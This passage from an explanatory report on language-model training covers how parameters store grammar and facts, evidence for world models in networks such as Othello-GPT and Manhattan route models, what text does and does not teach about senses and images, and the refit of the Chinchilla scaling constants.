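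GPT-2 large scored low partly because it was trained on web pages but tested on writing children's stories. Eldan and Li suggest that the variety of facts on the web may also overwhelm a small model and keep it from learning basic language. If so, a small model can lack room for language even though language takes little storage.

Word meaning is arguably partly knowledge of the world. Counting it as world knowledge instead of language would reduce the estimate for language even further, to about 480,000 bits, or 240,000 parameters.

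A more serious objection is that models don't have to store language the way people do, and a text predictor has to learn things the estimate leaves out. Mollica and Piantadosi did not count knowledge of which words tend to follow each other, how people structure a conversation, or how individual speakers differ. They say the first is hard to measure because it overlaps with grammar and meaning. Style and common phrasing matter on every page a model reads, so they could take up far more room than syntax.

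Large models also learn many languages. If a 7-billion-parameter model stored every word meaning separately for each language, a hundred languages at 12.5 million bits each would need 625 million parameters, or 9% of the model. Storing each meaning once and sharing it across languages would take far fewer. Grammar and vocabulary therefore probably leave most of a large model's capacity free. The 0.09% figure is much less certain than this conclusion, and the model does not necessarily use the free capacity for facts.

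### Capacity at 100 and 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li reached the capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, so a single pass over a corpus can include many exposures to the same fact. The researchers suggest that a model could encounter the capital of the United States 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia, and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

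Morris and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained models on random sequences. Their training length implies about 250 exposures per sequence for the largest dataset they tried on one network. The network stored little more than half as much from that dataset as from smaller ones, and the researchers expected the total to keep rising with further passes.

Most facts are much rarer than the capital of the United States. A fact that appears once per billion tokens takes 100 billion tokens of training to appear 100 times, and a trillion to appear 1,000 times. The table also shows rarer facts and how many exposures each would get in a run of 15 trillion tokens of fresh text.

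| The fact appears once per | Tokens for 100 exposures | Tokens for 1,000 exposures | Exposures in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 15,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 150 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 15 |

A large run therefore repeats a fact that appears once per billion tokens plenty of times. A fact that appears once per trillion tokens would need a run almost seven times longer to reach even 100 exposures.

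These exposure counts are not thresholds below which a model learns nothing. They describe how much a network stores when it has more facts to learn than room for them. A network with room to spare can learn nearly all its facts at 100 exposures, so parameters can partly replace repetition. To store a given number of bits, a network needs twice as many parameters at 100 exposures as at 1,000, but only a tenth as many tokens. By the formula for compute, training the larger network then costs

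2 × 1/10 = 1/5

as much. For facts that appear often enough, a larger model is a cheaper way to store them than more repetition, though it will cost more to run. The experiments only went up to 500 million parameters, and they did not measure capacity for facts with a handful of exposures, which are the ones a larger model would most need to pick up.

The biographies were also unusually clean, because they contained almost nothing except facts worth learning. In another experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the network had almost no chance of learning about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts was 20 times lower than with 100 exposures on clean text. With 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than that clean-text result, despite 80 times as much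 training.

When the other text repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm, so the damage seems to come from many facts that are each too rare to learn. When the researchers put a special marker in front of each useful biography, the loss of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The network stored ten times as much with the same facts, the same number of exposures and almost the same compute, because the marker distinguished the useful biographies from the other text. The researchers suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a document could have the same effect.

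### Rare facts in real text

Before these experiments, researchers had noticed the effect of repetition in models trained on web text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and others counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more likely models were to answer correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with very few relevant documents. Those models are now old, so the estimate is a poor guide to what current ones know, but the link between frequency and recall has held up.

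A newer experiment suggests that repetition alone does not explain which facts a network learns. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, also trained networks on invented biographies, but made some people much more common than others, as in real text. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times. Extra passes over the data did not help, even though they exposed the network to every fact more often. Larger networks learned facts that the small one never did.

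The small network had no storage left for more facts. Extra passes over the training data don't change the relative frequency of facts, so common facts still reduce the loss more per bit of storage and fill the network first. When a model fails on a rare fact, a developer therefore can't assume that it needs more text about that fact, because a larger model may learn it from the same text.

Pan and colleagues saw a similar cutoff in networks they trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Small networks could not answer questions about rarely mentioned subjects even after plenty of training, and larger networks had a cutoff at rarer facts. The researchers estimated how often each fact appeared from the popularity of its answer, so these frequencies are only approximate.

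Other work that Pan and colleagues review suggests that the number of exposures alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Gu and others (2025) found that a model hardly learns from a source that makes up too small a share of the training mix, and that the share needed depends on the model's size. Chang and others (2024) found that models gradually forget facts as training continues, and that training on duplicated text makes this worse. A hundred exposures spread through a training run may therefore have a different effect from a hundred in quick succession.

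### Why knowledge takes more text than grammar

Pan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, the Syntax-Knowledge model, for the order in which models learn. They imagine a source of text that produces each sentence by first picking a piece of knowledge and then putting it into words using a grammar. They ask how fast an ideal learner would improve at predicting this text.

A learner that hasn't yet learned the grammar and the facts needs extra bits per sentence, beyond the loss that no learner can remove. Pan and colleagues call these extra bits redundancy.

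The grammar has a fixed number of parameters. Each new sentence provides some information about them, and the total number of bits needed to specify them grows very slowly with the amount of text. The average number of bits per sentence over N sentences therefore falls almost as fast as 1/N.

Knowledge keeps growing. The model represents it with a process that statisticians describe as a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Each sentence is a customer and each table is a piece of knowledge. A new customer usually joins a table that is already popular, but sometimes starts a new one. Common facts therefore become very common, while new facts never stop arriving. A number *a* between 0 and 1 controls how often new tables appear, and after N sentences the number of different facts is roughly proportional to N^*a*. If each fact costs about the same number of bits to learn, the total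 cost also grows like N^*a*, and the cost per sentence is

N^*a* / N = 1 / N^(1−*a*)

Adding the two parts, and leaving out some slowly growing logarithms, gives an upper limit on the redundancy:

C_syn / N + C_knw / N^(1−*a*)

The constant C_syn depends on the size of the grammar, and C_knw on how much there is to learn about each fact.

Suppose *a* is 0.5. A learner that has read a billion sentences would need 10 billion to cut the grammar term to a tenth, but 100 billion to do the same for the knowledge term, which falls only with the square root of N. If the two constants were equal, the knowledge term would be 100 times as large as the grammar term after 10,000 sentences.

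The networks in the experiments behaved roughly as this predicts. At the start of training, the loss fell for everyone, however often they appeared in the data, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the network learning the sentence patterns. After that, it fell first for the most common people and later for rarer ones. When every person was equally common, the loss no longer fell smoothly as the network grew. It hardly moved until the network reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues suggest that uneven frequencies may even help a model by giving it an order in which to learn.

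But the theory assumes much of what it explains. It treats grammar as fixed in size and knowledge as growing without limit, so grammar is bound to need less storage in the long run. Real grammar has rare constructions that models learn late or not at all, and new words keep appearing as a corpus grows, so some of what people call language would behave like knowledge in this model. The formula also describes an ideal learner that never forgets or gets stuck, not the procedure actually used to train networks.

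### Extending the idea to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a similar theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which covers skills as well as facts. They suppose that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might continue a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. Each quantum is useful less often than the one before, with the frequency of the *k*th proportional to 1/*k*^*s*. A lower *s* means that rare quanta account for a larger share of all uses.

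If a model has learned the first *n* quanta, its remaining reducible loss comes from all the rarer ones and is proportional to 1/*n*^(*s*−1). Each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so *n* is proportional to the size of the model. Each quantum also takes a minimum number of examples to learn, and later quanta appear less often, so *n* grows only in proportion to the *s*th root of the amount of text.

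A toy task showed that this can work. The researchers gave networks 500 small puzzles. Each was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and some puzzles came up much more often than others. The networks mastered each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Although the two theories start from different assumptions, their formulas match if *s* is set to 1/*a*. With *s* = 2, and so *a* = 0.5, both predict that cutting the reducible loss from knowledge to a tenth takes 10 times as many parameters if only parameters are limited, or 100 times as much text if only text is limited.

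The real value of *s* is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues estimate 1.35 to 1.5 from their FineWeb-Edu networks. Michaud and colleagues estimated about 1.08 from how loss fell with model size in the Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens. They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted correctly and grouped them by which parameters each prediction depended on. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes implied a value of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

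| Basis for the estimate | *s* | *a* | Parameters for a tenfold cut | Text for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Pan and colleagues, high | 1.5 | 0.67 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Pan and colleagues, low | 1.35 | 0.74 | 720 times | 7,200 times |
| Michaud and colleagues, groups | 1.24 | 0.81 | 15,000 times | 150,000 times |
| Michaud and colleagues, loss | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1 trillion times | 10 trillion times |

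The answers differ so widely because a small change in *s* changes them enormously when *s* is close to 1. Part of the disagreement may come from the fitting, since Pan and colleagues allowed for some loss that no model can remove. The theories therefore support the claims that knowledge needs much more text than grammar and that *a* = 0.5 is probably optimistic, but we can't use them to work out how much text a developer would need.

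The evidence for separate quanta is also weaker in real text than in the toy task. Michaud and colleagues checked how the loss on individual tokens changed across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss dropped suddenly at one size for a few tokens, but it fell gradually for most. The researchers say this could be because most predictions draw on many quanta, but they admit it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process.

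They also acknowledge that their theory treats parameters and text as separate limits, although larger models learn more from the same text. If a larger model needs fewer examples of each fact, some of the text requirements in the table are too high, and a developer can use more compute to make up for some of the missing data.

For skills, the assumption of equal size is probably the least realistic. A general procedure, such as the one for addition, can take very little storage for how useful it is. Skills also build on each other. Liu and colleagues found that models mostly learn combined tasks no earlier than their components, and frequency alone does not explain this order. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network of dependencies might describe skills better than a single ranking.

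Pan and colleagues likewise leave reasoning and combinations of facts for later work. In both theories, a model must learn each piece of knowledge separately. But a model that has learned how objects move between rooms doesn't need 100 exposures to each object's location, because it can work out many of these locations from earlier text.

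## What text teaches about the world and what it leaves out

After learning grammar, a language model could develop a world model, an internal representation of how part of the world works, or it could learn a great many associations between words. Associations may give the same answers as a world model in familiar cases but fail in new ones, so which one the model learns affects how much it could gain from more text.

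Researchers have found something like a world model inside networks trained on data from small artificial worlds. Stricter tests suggest these models are often patchy, even when the network's predictions are nearly perfect. Text also conveys some kinds of knowledge, especially about the senses and movement, much less well than others.

### Finding an Othello board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a world model in a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained an 8-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network learned only to predict the next square in each list, without access to the board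 or the rules.

In new games, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, raised the error rate to only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, similar to the classifiers Zhang and colleagues used to test for grammar. They trained each probe to predict whether a square was empty, black or white from the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Linear probes, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with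 about 26% for an untrained network.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers adjusted the activations mid-run until the probe's output changed to a different disc on a chosen square, then let the network continue. They repeated the change in each later layer because those layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the old board.

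If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game could reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A list of memorised move sequences seems unlikely to produce this result.

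The linear probe had failed because it was trained to classify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network instead encodes whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe can read the board in this form, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations can change the network's moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

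### Maps of places and dates

The moves in an Othello game completely determine the state of its 64-square board, but ordinary text is much messier. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Meta's Llama-2 models, which had learned from text. They fed in names such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea" and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They did the same with dates, using historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines.

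The table gives the share of variation in location or date that the probes explained for names outside their training data. A perfect score is 1.

| What the probe predicted | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| When historical figures died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
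| When songs, films and books came out | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| When headlines appeared | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The New York dataset, which mostly contained obscure places such as schools and public housing, had the lowest scores but the largest relative gain from a bigger model. The Pythia models did noticeably worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion, though the two families differ in other ways.

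A probe could produce a good map even if the model stored only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and put every place near the middle of the right country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so a random guess would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in exactly the right position. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography, since it could still store membership of regions other than countries.

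They also found single neurons that respond to place or time. Fixing the value of one time neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film or book, so the model uses at least some of this information. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examines the same model using many of the same names, and looks for curved paths and surfaces in the activations instead of a single straight scale for each coordinate.

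Gurnee and Tegmark do not claim to have found a full world model. A map shows how places are arranged, but not what causes what. It might also come from associations, because texts tend to mention nearby places together. Earlier studies they cite recovered the rough relative positions of a few hundred well-known cities from such word statistics. A large enough set of associations can therefore contain a map, so the distinction between "world model" and "associations" is less sharp than it sounds. A more useful test is whether the representation is consistent enough to work in unfamiliar situations.

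### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's ability to predict legal moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but over 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

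The researchers tested their argument on networks that give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes from records of real taxi journeys and a map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on shortest routes. A second trained on "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after the researchers randomly varied street lengths to imitate traffic. A third trained on random walks through the city.

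Two new measures tested whether the networks had learned the street map. Compression measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection when the destination is also the same. Distinction measures whether it finds the continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. A correct map would score 1 on both.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
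|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.7 billion | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well by older standards. The first found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and probes could identify the current intersection from the activations of all three more than 90% of the time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's map can't be explained as a correct map with occasional mistakes.

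The gaps in the map reduced performance on detours. When the researchers forced the networks to take their least preferred legal turn at a random 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of turns, it fell to 6%, while the random-walk network still completed practically every route.

The noisy routes contained 14 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, and the network trained on them had about 17 times as many parameters, but its map was hardly any better. The random-walk network had the same number of parameters as the noisy-route network and was trained on less than three times as many tokens, yet it did far better. Adding routes of the same kind seems to have helped much less than making the routes more varied. A driver on a shortest route never turns away from the destination, so a network can predict such routes without learning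 where a wrong turn would lead.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on expert tournament games failed. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data, because the first network was trained on 20 million games and the second on only about 140,000.

They also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, so its compression score was only 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All of them are now old, so these scores mainly show that a model can give correct answers without a consistent picture of the situation.

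Researchers still use the Manhattan routes as a benchmark. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses them to test a training method in which a network predicts several tokens ahead instead of just the next one. This approach treats inconsistent maps as a problem with the training method rather than the amount of data.

### Orbits without gravity

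Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, explaining over 99.99% of the variation. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this is proportional to

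*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had organised its predictions around forces should need only a few examples.

The network did not learn the law of gravity. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. It was then trained on the forces in thousands of simulated systems, and a program searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search program was not at fault, because it found the correct law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

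One objection is that the network didn't need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. In the simulations, planets don't pull on each other, so every orbit is an ellipse and Kepler's rules are enough. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path, so the network could hardly have inferred it from the positions. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again found a nonsensical law. The objection still points to a general problem, which is that training to predict a sequence rewards whatever predicts it, and a model may be able to do that without learning the simplest explanation.

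Something similar seems to happen in Othello. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the real one, so it had kept enough of the board to choose legal moves. The earlier probes read nearly the whole board correctly, which fits less well with this result, though the two studies used different networks and tests.

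An incomplete world model can still make a new task much easier. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, could determine which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75% if it hadn't.

The type of network also matters. In a simple problem that required tracking a position on a line with five places, the transformer scored lower than the four other designs tested. Vafa and colleagues also cite Lemos and others (2023), who did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. The orbit experiment therefore probably did not fail because it had too few orbits.

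Unlike the orbit network, large language models have read Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, along with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Since the masses stay the same, anyone who recognised gravity could calculate the rest from a single known value and the distances. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and newer models may do better, but it shows that a model can have read a law and still not apply it when the problem doesn't mention it.

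### Smell, touch and movement

The gaps discussed so far concern structure that the training data could in principle reveal, but some knowledge may hardly be in text at all. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models understand about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. They covered qualities that don't depend directly on the senses, such as how emotional a word is, and how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each sense or by moving parts of the body.

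The researchers also compared how similar words were to one another overall. For example, pasta and roses may have similar ratings for smell, but pasta looks and tastes much more like noodles. A model could get many individual ratings right and still misjudge how similar such words are.

The models matched people best on the non-sensory qualities, less well on the sensory ones and worst on the motor ones. This order makes sense if models learn mainly from what people write down. People write far more about the sadness of funerals than about which muscles they use to open a jar.

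Training on images appears to help. The researchers compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from both images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The models trained on images were closer to people, particularly on qualities related to vision. The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because the models also differ in size and training text, among other things. But images are a plausible cause, since a general improvement would not obviously be greater for qualities related to vision.

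Ratings are also a fairly easy test of this kind of knowledge, because the answers are just numbers assigned to words. A model could learn that people throw balls with their hands and match the human ratings perfectly without encoding anything that would help a robot throw a ball.

### What text teaches a model about images

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied directly how training on text affects vision. In more than 100 experiments, they trained language models on different kinds of text and connected them to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers. They then trained each model on 1 million captioned images and 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which included images. The images stayed the same, so differences in the final scores had to come from the text or model size.

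In one set of experiments, researchers trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, food or the general web. They then gave the models 16 visual tests in four groups: general questions about pictures, questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations. The models that did best on the vision-centric tasks had trained on text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text that describes how things look, such as writing about art and food.

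Scores improved as the share of text with reasoning increased, up to about 75% of the total. A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon made little difference. In a search over mixtures, the best was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. It scored 32.7% on average, compared with 30.7% for the worst, so the exact percentages probably don't matter much.

The researchers conclude that models learn visual reasoning and visual perception from text in different ways. More reasoning text helped with reasoning tasks with all three vision encoders they used. Perception benefited most from varied web text and depended more than reasoning did on the encoder and the training images. When they removed the training examples about perception, scores fell most on general questions and on reading text and charts.

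They then trained two larger models, with 7 billion parameters each, on 1 trillion tokens. The first used the mixture that had worked best for language. The second used one with more code, mathematics and reference text, but less literature and visual description.

| Visual test | Language mixture | Mixture with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.9% | 49.6% |
| Knowledge | 28.4% | 29.0% |
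| Reading text and charts | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Vision-centric tasks | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| Overall | 37.3% | 38.6% |

The second model did better overall even though it had read less about what things look like. But it gained most on general questions and on reading text and charts, which the researchers class as mostly perception. It hardly improved on the two groups of questions that depend more on reasoning. This doesn't fit their explanation very well. With only one model per mixture, some of the differences could be due to chance.

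The more reliable finding is that training on text can teach a model a good deal that later helps it with images. Han and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models wrote programs that drew scenes, and vision systems trained on those pictures worked on real photographs. Their own experiments cover only still images, so they don't test what text teaches about movement.

### Where more text would help

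More text could probably supply many facts that people have written down but that appear too rarely in the training data, such as the locations of obscure buildings in New York. The higher scores of the largest Llama-2 model suggest that more parameters would also help.

For learning general rules, the kind of text probably matters more than the amount. Like the shortest taxi routes, much ordinary writing records what people normally do and leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Another trillion tokens of it might teach a model less about the world than a smaller amount of text about mistakes, exceptions and unusual situations. Some failures would remain even then, since the chatbots in the force experiment failed despite having surely read the relevant law.

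Text is least likely to supply the fine detail of what people see, feel and do with their bodies. A description of a colour or a movement leaves out most of what a camera or a hand would register, and in experiments by Han and colleagues, more visual descriptions helped little once the models had trained on a modest amount. Text may be more useful as preparation for learning this kind of detail. After training on text, Han and colleagues' models needed only a few million images and instructions to start answering questions about pictures, although even the best of the larger models got fewer than 40% of the answers right.

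## How compute and data trade off while fresh text lasts

A developer with plenty of fresh text can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more tokens. Increasing both at about the same rate lowers the average loss most. The best balance varies by ability, though, because models need relatively more parameters to answer factual questions and relatively more text to write code.

### The Chinchilla experiment

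In early 2022, most of the largest language models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size. Their developers were following Kaplan and others (2020), who had advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

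They looked for the best split in three ways. In the first, they trained each size of model for four lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and divided each between parameters and tokens in many ways. At every budget, a medium-sized model had the lowest loss. Smaller models had too few parameters, and larger ones used up the budget after too few tokens. In the third, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

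Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from all three methods that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. They trace their disagreement with Kaplan and others partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the parameters. A model reaches its lowest loss if the learning rate declines over its whole training run. Kaplan and others used the same schedule for every training length, so a model they measured partway through had a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point.

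The DeepMind team tested the rule on a large model by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training the company's earlier model Gopher, which has four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
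| Trivia questions, answered from memory (TriviaQA) | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| Search-engine questions, answered from memory (Natural Questions) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| Pronouns that need common sense (Winogrande) | 70.1% | 74.9% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on a few subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also used a better procedure for updating its parameters, so Hoffmann and colleagues can't credit the whole improvement to the new split. Still, Chinchilla recalled more facts with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so a lack of storage can't have been Gopher's main limitation.

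### The formula, term by term

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. In principle, it reflects the part of text that nobody could predict. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows.

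B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a finite amount of text. The models in these experiments read each token at most once, so a model with less text also made fewer updates to its parameters. The term therefore combines the effects of having too few different sentences and too little training, and the formula can't separate them.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give

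406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 nats from finite size

410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.163 nats from finite text

Adding E brings the predicted loss to about 1.94 nats. E makes up almost nine tenths of that total, and no amount of compute or text would remove it.

### Was data the constraint?

The blogger nostalgebraist used these constants in *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, to illustrate how developers might be running out of data for larger models (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla scaling*). The sums above show why data looked like the limiting factor. Chinchilla's finite training text adds twice as much to its loss as its finite size does. For Gopher, finite size adds 0.05 and finite text adds 0.25. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's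 1.937.

But the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI noticed that the formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while DeepMind's other two methods recommended about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula to the rest.

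They found two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because β is an exponent on a very large number. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants. The DeepMind team confirmed this and traced it to averaging the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up.

The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. This table repeats the calculation for Chinchilla and adds the formula's predictions for doubling each input. Both doublings use the same amount of compute.

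| Constants | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite text | Gain from twice the parameters | Gain from twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Published, without rounding | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

With the published constants, doubling the text removes about 60% more loss than doubling the parameters. With the refit constants, the two doublings remove almost the same amount of loss, so data was not the bottleneck for Chinchilla.

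We should expect this near-tie because the DeepMind team chose Chinchilla's size and training length to be close to the best split, where moving compute from one input to the other gains nothing. As long as the text lasts, real progress requires more of both. In the refit, halving the loss above E takes about 7 times as many parameters and 7 times as many tokens, or nearly 50 times the compute.

The refit still supports a weaker version of the data argument for models like Gopher. It attributes 0.05 nats of Gopher's loss to finite size and 0.13 to finite text, so doubling Gopher's training text would have helped almost three times as much as doubling its parameters. But limited text is no longer an absolute barrier. According to the refit, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla after training on 300 billion tokens, though it would need about 7 times as much compute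 as Chinchilla.

Gopher trained on relatively little text because DeepMind used its compute for more parameters, not because the company had run out of text. The collection Gopher trained on held more than 2 trillion tokens, a figure that can be worked out from the share of each source that Chinchilla covered when it trained on the same collection.

The faulty formula also overestimated how much text future models would need. It gave 94 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters, while DeepMind's first method gave 21 trillion. A developer could still run out of text, but at a considerably larger scale than the faulty formula implied.

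Developers have since shifted the balance the other way, often training a model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama-3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. If the refitted constants applied to it, its finite size would add 0.081 nats to its loss and its finite training text only 0.032. These figures are rough because the constants come from a different corpus and much shorter runs, but parameters now look like the scarcer input for such a model.

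### How far to trust the split

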